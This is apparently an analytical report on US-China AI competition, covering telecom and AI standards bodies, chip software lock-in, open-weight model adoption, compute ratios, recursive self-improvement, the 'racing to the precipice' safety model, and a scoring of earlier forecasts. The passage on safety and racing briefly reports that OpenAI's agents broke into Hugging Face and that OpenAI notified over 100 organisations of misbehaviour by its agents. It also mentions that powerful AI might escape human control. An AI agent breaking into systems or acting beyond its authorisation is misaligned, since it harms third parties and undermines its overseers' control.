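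Huawei's patent royalties have been modest for a company of its size. In 2021 it capped its royalty at $2.50 per 5G phone. Even if it collected the full amount on all of the roughly 1.2 billion smartphones sold in a year, it would receive $3 billion. In 2022 it earned about $560 million from licensing all its patents, or 0.6 percent of its revenue, while Qualcomm's licensing business earned more than ten times as much. Polar codes also did not protect Huawei's sales of network equipment, as the British ban of 2020 showed.

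The facial-recognition proposals targeted government buyers. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies shaping ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance, which poorer countries often adopt as policy. The ITU approved some of this work, including a standard architecture for intelligent video surveillance in 2019. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese companies were already supplying AI surveillance technology to 63 countries that year. The standards can't explain sales that came before them, though they may have made later sales easier.

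Huawei's "New IP" was far more ambitious. In September 2019 the company asked the ITU to begin work on a new version of the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules that networks use to address and deliver packets of data. The current internet does not guarantee when a packet will arrive. New IP was meant to offer firmer delivery guarantees and build more security into the network. It would also have allowed addresses to identify services, people or content instead of devices.

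Press reports in March 2020 said Huawei's proposed network design included a "shut up command" for blocking communications. Huawei responded by narrowing the plan to industrial networks, such as those in factories, but the ITU study group rejected it in December 2020 after a "significant number of objections". Chatham House (2022) argued that the design would put surveillance data in the hands of network companies and the governments they work with. Since the rejection, Huawei and the Chinese government have promoted IPv6+, a label for several technologies that work with the existing protocol and that engineers were already developing in industry bodies.

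A related Chinese proposal came closer to approval. It would have used a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, to manage the internet's names and addresses. It reached the ITU's final comment period in late 2021, when British delegates raised objections that stopped it.

### Why counting proposals overstates influence

China had been by far the most active country in this area before New IP failed. Nikkei reported in 2020 that Chinese organisations had sent the ITU 830 documents on wired communications the previous year, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. But a company can raise such a count by splitting one idea into several papers or submitting small corrections, and some Chinese local governments encourage volume by paying companies bonuses for standards work. Ignored papers also count as much as those that become standards.

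Leadership posts are more informative, because their holders help decide what a committee discusses. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* credits them with "considerable agenda-setting power". The US-China Business Council found that the number of ISO committee secretariats held by China rose by more than 70 percent between 2011 and 2020. On SC 42, however, China has only one of the 19 officers' positions listed in the committee's 2025 plan. The United States and Ireland have four each, Japan three and Britain two. An American will chair the committee until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

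China's one post is in the group on computational methods, whose projects include measuring AI performance, training efficiency and inference. This work is closer to the design of real systems than most of SC 42's work, so a count of posts may understate the importance of China's role. A count can also overstate a country's position in AI, as it does for Ireland, which holds four posts but is not expected to dominate the field.

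The head of a standards body has limited power over what its members adopt. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, was the ITU's Secretary-General when its members rejected New IP. 9DASHLINE reports that he brought the ITU closer to Beijing's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, but he could not override the members who objected to New IP. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won the election to succeed him in 2022.

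China does better when governments vote on broad principles. Hulvey (2022) studied votes on a renegotiated ITU treaty and found that arguments about national sovereignty attracted more support than liberal ones, especially from countries outside either camp. The African Group eventually adopted China's position. But governments can decline to sign a treaty, and Mueller and Yoo report that fewer than half of the ITU's members signed its revised telecommunications treaty in 2012.

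### Beijing's and Washington's current plans

In 2021 Beijing adopted a national standards strategy that called for more Chinese participation in international bodies. In 2024 it issued guidelines for the AI industry, with 2026 targets of creating more than 50 new national and industry standards and helping to draft more than 20 international ones. The second target is quite modest next to SC 42's 61 active projects, and helping to draft a standard gives a country much less influence than controlling the draft.

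China has also created its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025 partly to help countries coordinate their technical standards. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as Stan reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes aims such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no power to write binding standards.

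WAICO could still help China organise votes elsewhere. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted on a draft and nobody else did, it would need 37 votes to pass. WAICO's 29 founders would fall eight short, even if they were all participating members and voted together. They would have more than enough votes to block a draft, though, which could matter if Washington wanted its own approach to become an international standard.

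The United States relies more on selling products. A July 2025 executive order created a programme to export the full American AI stack, under which groups of companies propose packages for government backing. The Foundation for American Innovation, which called for such a programme, lists standards-setting among its tools. The idea is that if a ministry abroad buys the whole package, it will build its later systems to work with it.

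Washington is also working on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. In February 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests Chinese models, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports American companies in international standards bodies, encourages open protocols and funds research on agent security and identity. An agent that can spend money or read private files needs a way to show whose it is and what it may do, so these standards could become important quickly. But companies had settled on some of the basic protocols before the initiative began.

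### Standards that nobody voted on

CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, dates from 2007, well before today's language models. It is the strongest case of an early leader keeping a standard, but it ties small customers to Nvidia more than large ones. Suppose that moving a company's code from CUDA to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, costs $5 million in engineers' time. To recover that cost, a company that spends $20 million on chips needs Huawei's to be 25 percent cheaper for the same work, while a company that spends $1 billion needs them to be only 0.5 percent cheaper.

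The largest developers have found ways around CUDA. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Software such as PyTorch, in which most researchers write their models, also hides much of the difference between chips.

Huawei said in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source so that outside programmers could improve it. Developers have so far had mixed results training models on Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported that month that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on them, met persistent failures and returned to Nvidia for training while still using Huawei for inference. In January 2026 Z.ai announced that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware.

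American export controls probably weaken CUDA's hold in China, because developers who cannot count on getting Nvidia chips have a reason to do the work of switching, most of which they need to do only once. Huawei's shortage of chips limits how far CANN can spread abroad for now. If Huawei's chip output grows as much by 2030 as it does in Epoch AI's scenario, foreign customers will find software that Chinese developers have spent years fixing.

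The protocols that connect agents to tools do much less to tie customers to one supplier. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it the next year. The protocol gives models a common way to reach a database, a calendar or any other program, so programmers do not need to write a separate connector for each model. Alibaba's cloud service began supporting it in April 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Anthropic reported then that more than 10,000 active public servers were using it.

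The Model Context Protocol is an American standard, but it gives American companies little control over anyone. Nobody pays a royalty to use it, and a company whose tools all follow it can replace Claude with Kimi, a Chinese model, fairly easily. Chinese companies also benefit from the request format OpenAI designed. DeepSeek accepts it, so customers can switch to DeepSeek without rewriting their programs.

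Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, reported in spring 2026 that Chinese models had accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the previous year. Alibaba's Qwen family had passed 700 million downloads by January. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese models handled 4.1 trillion tokens in one week of February 2026, compared with 2.9 trillion for American ones.

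These figures overstate China's share of actual use. Download counts leave out people who use ChatGPT, and a single company's servers may download the same small model thousands of times. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while most customers of American models go directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A rate of 4.1 trillion tokens a week is about 18 trillion a month, less than 2 percent of the 980 trillion that Google alone reported for a month in 2025.

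The downloads matter for researchers and small companies, who often build on whichever open-weight model is easiest to adapt. Thousands of specialised models now derive from Qwen. But Alibaba earns nothing when users run Qwen on their own computers, and they can choose another base model for their next project.

### Do early leaders fix the rules for good?

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a small early lead can become permanent. Suppose that two technologies, A and B, compete for two kinds of customer. The first kind values A at 10 and B at 8, the second kind the reverse, and every existing user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next customer. Once A has a lead of more than 20 users, even customers who prefer B will choose A, because

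8 + 0.1 × (A's lead) > 10.

From then on everybody buys A, and its lead grows with every sale. This path dependence supports the view that Washington should sell its stack abroad before China can.

Arthur's result assumes that the technologies stay the same. If A leads by 25 users and B then becomes worth 5 more to every customer, both kinds of customer will choose B. A lead lasts only while its network benefits outweigh the improvement in the rival product, and AI products improve unusually fast.

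The historical record is similarly mixed. The ITU backed X.25, a standard for data networks, in the 1970s and then helped develop OSI, a rival set of internet protocols. Both had official approval and some early users. They lost to TCP/IP, the protocols the internet uses now, partly because OSI was complicated and slow to arrive, as Mueller and Yoo recount. But once TCP/IP connected the world's networks, it became extremely hard to replace. Even IPv6, an official upgrade from the 1990s with far more addresses, has taken decades to reach about half of internet users.

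Leadership in AI software has changed much faster. Google's TensorFlow was the leading tool for writing models in the late 2010s, but researchers abandoned it for PyTorch within a few years. Meta's Llama was the usual starting point for open-weight work in 2023 and 2024, but Qwen had overtaken it by the end of 2025. People could use TensorFlow or Llama regardless of what others chose, whereas two computers must follow the same network protocol to communicate. Early leadership is therefore worth most where products must connect or where years of code depend on one supplier, and least for the models themselves.

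Much of the concern about standards is political as well as commercial. DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* (2025) argues that the country that writes the standards also decides "whose values those networks embody". The Internet Governance Project's *About that Chinese reinvention of the internet* (2020) calls this idea a fiction because governments already censor and spy on their citizens under the current standards.

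Mueller and Yoo offer the most careful version of that doubt. China built its system of control on the ordinary internet, without New IP, using website licences, state-controlled connections to the outside world, and rules that hold companies responsible for what their users post. In a passage that ChinAI quotes, they add that the existing internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran, so a Chinese version should be no more likely to make other governments repressive.

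Their argument is persuasive for protocols that carry data without regard to its meaning, but it applies less well to language models, which write the answers people read. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. A country that adopts a Chinese model for its schools could import some of that bias without any official noticing.

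Even so, anyone who runs an open-weight model can modify it. ChinAI gives the example of Perplexity, an American AI search company, which offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship and later let subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen. Many Chinese models, in turn, were trained on American chips. ChinAI's author, Jeffrey Ding, concludes that an all-American or all-Chinese stack is fanciful.

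That may go too far for governments, which can insist on a single supplier for security reasons. But it describes private companies well, and it makes exporting a stack a less reliable way to set the rules, since a ministry that buys an American data centre can still run China's Qwen models on it.

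## Judging what a lead would be worth and how long it would last

Standards and software can keep some customers from switching for years, but most supporters of the closing-window argument expect a lasting advantage to come from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group treats this as a spectrum. Developers have used AI for years to write code and tune chips. Models that build their successors without human help do not exist yet, though they may be close.

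### How a lead could compound

A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment on chips and decides what to try next. If models can do this work, a developer with more chips can run more copies of them and more experiments at once. The better methods they find go into the next model, which does better research and may also need fewer chips to run, so the same data centre can run more copies of it. A rival with fewer chips goes through this cycle more slowly and falls further behind each time, unless it can copy what the leader learns.

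The cycle speeds up only if good ideas do not become too hard to find. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the software's efficiency r times. If r is 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the second takes about four months and the third about three. If r is 0.5, the second takes 12 months and the third 24. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated r from past progress and got values above 1 for computer vision and below 1 for a chess program, so we cannot tell from the historical record which case applies to language models.

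A shortage of chips could also slow the cycle. Experiments already account for much of developers' spending on research compute, and a thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips. A country with more chips would reach this limit later.

A recent change in reasoning models may make extra chips more valuable. According to James Tillman in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, early reasoning models stopped improving once they used more compute on a task than they had on tasks in training. Some newer ones keep improving well beyond that point. Tillman thinks developers learned to achieve this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. A developer could then use 10²⁴ operations on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient training algorithm, without having trained the model on many problems of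 that size. This would take 10,000 H100s about four days at 30 percent of their rated speed. A Chinese developer could do this too, but far less often.

### How much AI speeds up research today

Evidence from early 2026 suggests that AI speeds up programmers, but the size of the gain is uncertain. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI and others without. In early 2025, they took 19 percent longer with AI. In results published in February 2026, programmers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The true gain was probably larger, because many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Models have also improved considerably since then.

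A survey of 16 Anthropic staff, also published in February, reported much bigger gains. Their median estimate was that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. Such estimates can be badly wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them down.

Faster coding also speeds up research as a whole by less than it might seem. If a researcher spends 40 percent of the working week on code and AI makes that part ten times as fast, the week's work takes 64 percent as long, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. For a much larger gain, AI would have to choose and interpret experiments as well. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says there is empirical evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but that it is less clear how much this will accelerate AI's capabilities.

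*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes AI as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation of research is coming, but specialists disagree about where the trend is heading. The AI Futures Project has forecast that the crucial period will be 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. If so, the United States would enter that period with most of its present advantage in chips.

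### Nine times the compute

Parrack, writing for Forethought in October 2026, argues that the advantage worth having is the American lead in compute, about 9 to 1, rather than the lead of a few months in models. Parrack is considering whether the United States could slow its frontier research for safety without losing too much, but the argument is relevant to any lead. More compute speeds up research and lets a country run more AI workers across its economy and armed forces.

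Research speeds up less than in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Writing research speed as compute to the power α gives

3.5^α = 1.9, so α ≈ 0.51.

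Speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of compute. The American developer could match its rival's speed with 29 percent of the compute it would otherwise use for research. Or it could use twice as much compute as its rival, work about 1.4 times as fast, and still have 43 percent left for safety and security.

The advantage in AI workers is closer to the full 9 to 1. Parrack adds that it could reach 17 to 1 if China put half of its compute into research. If China has 1 unit of compute in total and the United States has 9, China would have 0.5 left for other uses. American developers would have 8.5 left if together they matched China's research compute. But American companies compete with one another, and if five of them each put 0.5 into research, the ratio would be 13 to 1.

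If the United States does AI research 1.9 times as fast as China, as estimated, and shares nothing, its lead should grow by almost six months every year. Epoch AI's measurements show no such steady growth since 2023. Either the real difference in speed was smaller, or Chinese developers kept learning from American work. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or research secrets. No American developer is currently on track to protect itself against a determined government. A lead in compute is harder to steal than a lead in models, but copying would still remove much of its value.

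One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs apart. Chinese companies may have been able to use 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By Parrack's formula, a project with all of them would do research about 1.3 times as fast as OpenAI, even if OpenAI used all its own chips. Without the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the project and OpenAI would be about equally fast. This is a serious objection for any single American company, though pooling would leave China no chips for anything else.

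Another objection is that export controls could fail while American developers slow down. Rhodium Group's lowest projection for 2030 is an American lead in compute of 3 to 1. If the ratio between leading developers shrank in proportion, from 3.5 to about 1.2, the American advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 to 1.1. The United States could still run three times as many AI workers as China, so a lead in deployment would survive much better than a lead in research.

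The United States might also slow down too much by mistake and let China pull ahead. At 1.9 times China's research speed, American developers could make up three months of Chinese progress in a little over three months. But that speed assumes both countries have equally good models, and if China were ahead, its models would be better at AI research. The United States would also have to notice quickly that it had fallen behind, which is difficult if the best Chinese model is secret. Parrack's argument is therefore fairly strong while AI research still depends mostly on people and chips. It is weaker if r turns out to be well above 1, because a short lead could then grow before the other side had time to respond.

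Talent and manufacturing are also sources of growth. Freedom Frequency describes another cycle, in which American developers' higher revenue and larger stocks of compute attract talented researchers, many of them from China. But China could build more robots even if it lost the contest in software. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at Forethought, writes in *Tom Davidson's Shortform* that it is "genuinely unclear" which country would win an industrial explosion after superintelligence, when AI would drive very rapid growth in factories and machines.

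### Ding's case for a slower contest

Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI thinks the whole timetable is wrong. In his book on technology and the rise of great powers, he studied how more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, spread through economies, and found that they took decades to have their full effect. On this view, a country gains most by using a new technology widely, and inventing it a few months earlier matters little.

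Factory electrification shows why the process was slow. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of American factories' mechanical power at the end of the century and passed half only around 1920. At first, many owners replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to each machine. The big gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and engineers who knew how to design them.

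Ding found a similar pattern in the armed forces. Electrification changed them over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than the most striking new weapons. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government to field a new military capability within weeks. Ding replies that AI's role in drones has been overhyped, and that AI drones still have many problems to fix before they can be used on a large scale.

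Even software companies have to reorganise to use AI, and an army or a hospital would find this much harder. Ding cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any of its code by hand. Their main job became designing the environment the AI worked in, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its poor code.

Ding also denies that China would be better at putting equally good models to use. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies such as Alibaba. He has also found that China lags significantly in efficiently sharing technologies, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry, an area many Americans regard as a Chinese strength.

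A reader of ChinAI objected that, apart from one sentence, Ding dismisses the possibility of recursive self-improvement. That is a little unfair, since Ding offers the OpenAI experiment as evidence about AI that builds AI. But the experiment shows only how one team coped with the models of its day. A much better model might clean up its own code, and an AI worker that can use email and ordinary office software needs less new equipment than an electric motor did. Some uses need hardly any reorganisation. For example, a government with a model that finds software flaws can use it against a rival whose companies have never adopted AI, although Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

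### Adoption in the two economies

Surveys from 2025 suggest that individuals are adopting AI far faster than factories adopted electricity. A survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 55 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. China's official internet information centre counted 515 million users that June, or 37 percent of the population. By December it counted 602 million, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

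Businesses have moved more slowly. At the end of 2025 only about 18 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in any part of their business. This supports Ding's argument, because changing how a company works is harder than trying a chatbot. Good comparable figures for Chinese firms are scarce.

Microsoft estimated that 28 percent of working-age Americans and 16 percent of working-age Chinese used AI in the second half of 2025. The company has little data on the use of Chinese apps, so its figure for China may be too low. Still, the United States leads in both comparisons by about 1.5 to one or somewhat more, not far from Ding's ratio of two to one for cloud computing.

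So far, these numbers count against Anthropic's fear that China would gain more than the US from equally good models by deploying them faster. They also show that people can take up AI much faster than they took up earlier technologies, so Ding's estimate of decades may be too long. China's user numbers are growing quickly enough that the American lead in adoption could disappear within a few years.

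Compute also matters for adoption. RAND points out that Chinese companies lack the economies of scale that let American ones deploy AI broadly, try many approaches and reinvest savings from greater efficiency. If AI systems become useful enough as workers that everyone wants them, the number of chips could limit adoption more than the number of trained engineers. That would favour the United States on Ding's own measure.

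### Do both countries want the same prize?

The two countries are in a race only if they are pursuing the same goal. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. China's "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council launched in August 2025, set targets of 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

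Chan describes separate contests over cheaper models, wider use, and robots and vehicles. Chinese developers rely heavily on models that activate only part of their parameters for each token, and on number formats that need less memory. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The United States is ahead in driverless cars and the models that control robots, but Chan thinks American firms may struggle to match China's production.

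The US and China are also putting money into different areas. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The Chinese government has set up a $138 billion venture capital fund with robotics as a key target.

This does not prove that Beijing would be content to stay behind at the frontier. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's approach partly to constraints on its industry. A government short of chips has good reason to emphasise cheap models and factory robots. Beijing might change its priorities if it had more chips, or if an American developer came close to full recursive self-improvement. A sudden effort to gather chips into one project would be a sign of that change.

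It is also unclear what winning would mean. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks whether an advantage could overcome the other side's countermeasures, work at scale and outlast the next model release. A model that disabled an opponent's air defences would pass that test, unlike a higher benchmark ranking. Lawfare argues that the AI race, unlike the race to the moon, has no finish line, and that countries with the means to build new weapons have usually acquired them soon after a rival did. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Full recursive self-improvement could break this pattern, but only if it gave the leader a usable advantage before the other side copied it.

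### Would a large lead make AI safer?

Anthropic expects a close race to make developers careless and a large American lead to give them time for safety work. The best-known model of this problem is in "Racing to the precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford University. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

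A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. The follower can win only if its safety level is lower than s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Winning that way would give it a payoff of almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Cutting corners therefore pays whenever

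s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ ÷ e.

The leader can choose a safety level up to Δ ÷ e without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. The table shows the probability of disaster at that level.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity of 0.4 | Enmity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

A larger lead makes AI safer in this model, but halving enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. EA Forum's *AI race* adds that teams take more precautions when μ is high, because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. Technology largely determines μ, but governments can reduce enmity by building trust or sharing technology.

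In Armstrong and colleagues' model, better intelligence about a rival's progress can increase the danger. When μ and e are both 0.8, two teams that know neither team's capability each choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both capabilities, the average safety level falls to 0.33, because they often find that they are close and cut corners.

Ding quotes the paper to cast doubt on Anthropic's claim. According to the passage, when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes things worse at low levels of capability but better at higher ones. This result concerns the number of teams, so it does not refute the claim that a bigger gap between two rivals helps, but Anthropic cannot rely on the model either.

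The relevant gap is between the two leading teams, and for now both are American. A longer lead over China would do little to stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from racing one another, unless they or the government used the extra time to agree on limits. American companies may be less hostile to one another than the two countries are, which would help. But the American lead did not prevent the failures of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, Parrack reports.

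Washington also cannot raise the American advantage (Δ) while holding Beijing's hostility (e) constant. Strict chip controls might double the advantage, but if they also doubled the hostility, Δ ÷ e would stay the same. Ding warns that tighter controls could undermine cooperation on safety, especially if the two countries ever need features built into chips to verify an agreement. Anthropic says that a strong American lead would make successful talks with China more likely. Neither has much evidence, since no such agreement has been tried.

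The model may overstate how much caution reduces capability, because in it each unit of safety uses up a unit of capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety concerns affect the race too little to matter. If so, even a modest lead leaves room for precautions, and developers cannot use competition with China as a reason to skip them.

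The model also ends as soon as somebody wins, but a Chinese developer could still build an equally dangerous system a year after an American one, with fewer precautions. The American lead would prevent a disaster from the Chinese system only if the leader used that year to develop defences, share safety methods with China or stop the Chinese project. Bauschard adds that AI powerful enough to overwhelm China might not stay under American control.

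## Scoring earlier claims that the window was closing

Prominent Americans have warned since at least 2017 that China was about to catch up in AI, so readers can judge a new claim that the window will close in two or three years partly by how the earlier warnings turned out. To score a forecast fairly, one has to find its original wording, because many well-known predictions look different in the original. One also has to decide what would count as right before looking at the result.

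Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) attributes the prediction in its title to Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he was paraphrasing the Chinese government's AI plan when he said that China would catch up by 2020 and be "better than us" by 2025. When an audience member later asked about the next five years, Schmidt gave his own forecast. He expected the American lead to last that long while China caught up extremely quickly, after which the two would "kind of be at the same level, possibly".

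That forecast fell due in November 2022. The nearest convenient comparison comes from Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Stanford figures in Fortune (2026). On Arena's scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of the votes equal to

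1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 300-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 85 percent. Schmidt was therefore right that the American lead would last, at least in chatbots. No outcome could have proved the rest of his forecast wrong, because he qualified it with "possibly".

The other claims come from six sources. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the wording of China's plan. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Schmidt chaired it. The commission published its *Final Report Executive Summary* in March 2021. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out an aim for chips in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) and founded an investment firm that stands to profit if he is right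 about AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), and Lennart Heim wrote *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), which RAND later republished.

| Source | Original claim | Type | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiChina (China's plan), July 2017 | China level by 2020 and world-leading in some technologies by 2025 | Target | 2020 and 2025 | Arguably met, but vague |
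| Schmidt, November 2017 | US ahead for five years, then "possibly" level | Forecast | November 2022 | US still ahead |
| *Final Report Executive Summary*, March 2021 | China able to overtake within a decade if trends continue | Conditional warning | 2031 | Open |
| Sullivan, September 2022 | US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies | Policy aim | None | Cannot be scored |
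| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Forecast | End of 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people, most likely in 2026–27 | Forecast | End of 2027 | Open |
| Heim, April 2025 | Chinese models likely to match American ones in 2025 | Forecast | End of 2025 | Wrong on Epoch AI's index |

### Targets that could hardly fail

China's goal for 2025 covered only some technologies, so it was much weaker than Schmidt's paraphrase. The plan also claimed that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition in 2017, so by its own account China had met the goal eight years early. It can also point to newer successes. Fortune reports that China leads in the number of AI patents and publications and in robot rollout, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rates two Chinese video generators well above those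 of OpenAI and Google.

In March 2021, the American commission called China "an AI peer in many areas" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). That supports the Chinese claim about the 2020 goal of drawing level, but the commission was asking Congress for billions of dollars and had a reason to rate its rival highly. The plan's financial targets are more exact, including a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, but the total depends on which companies officials count as core.

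It would be even harder to show that Sullivan's goal had been missed. In 2021 Schmidt wanted the United States to be "two generations ahead of China" in chips, according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, and that target can be checked by counting generations. Sullivan said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and called for the largest possible lead instead. This may be a sensible instruction to officials, but any lead, however small, might be the largest possible. People who cite the speech as an early prediction about AI are treating a policy goal as a forecast.

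The commission said the United States had already entered a "window of vulnerability" and that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the leader within a decade if trends did not change. An American lead in 2031 would not prove the commission wrong, because China could have had the ability to overtake the United States without doing so.

### Forecasts that named a date

Heim's forecast is the easiest to check. On 29 April 2025, the day his article appeared, OpenAI's o3 led Epoch AI's capabilities index with 146.8 points, and Alibaba's Qwen3, released that day, scored 139.4. At the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3, so the gap had gone from 7.4 points to 8.7. The scores are too imprecise to show that the gap widened, but it clearly had not closed. Qwen3-Max nearly matched o3's April score, but by then the leading American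 score had risen about seven points.

Heim's forecast looks better on other measures. By March 2026 the American lead on Arena was down to 39 points, so voters should prefer the American model only 56 percent of the time. Asia Society put the gap at two to three months, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 14. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could therefore call the forecast either a failure or a near miss. Neither verdict would refute Heim's main argument, which was that parity in models would matter less than the American lead in compute.

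Of Aschenbrenner's dozens of claims, those about technology have held up best. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) cites a graduate-level science test on which the best model scored about 60 percent when he wrote. He expected models to master it within "the next generation or two", and by May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94 percent. His political forecasts were less accurate. The leading American developers had not merged into a national project, Congress had not spent trillions on one, and Washington had loosened export controls that he expected it to tighten. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since reversed part of that loosening, and his deadline for a government project is still up to two years away.

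Aschenbrenner's record on China is mixed. *How did Leopold do?*, a March 2026 assessment written largely by Anthropic's Claude, says he was right about most specifics, including 7-nanometre chips, but did not foresee that China would innovate independently. That seems too generous about chips. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, he argued that 7-nanometre chips were good enough and that power and construction would limit the largest training clusters more than chips would. So far, China has had plenty of power and too few chips. He saw a good chance that the country would make them on a large scale within "a few years", which may still happen.

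404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes Amodei's forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026–27. That period has a year left. Scoring the forecast requires deciding which things count, and whether a model has to do them as well as an expert or only as well as a typical person. If people wait until January 2028 to decide, they will probably choose the test that supports their own view.

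The essay also forecast that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, "at least temporarily". Chinese companies together may have had access to that many chips by the end of 2025, but no single Chinese developer had close to that many. A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an online discussion of the essay, objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately, though it might lack the chips to run enough copies.

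### Deadlines that moved, and progress that did not wait

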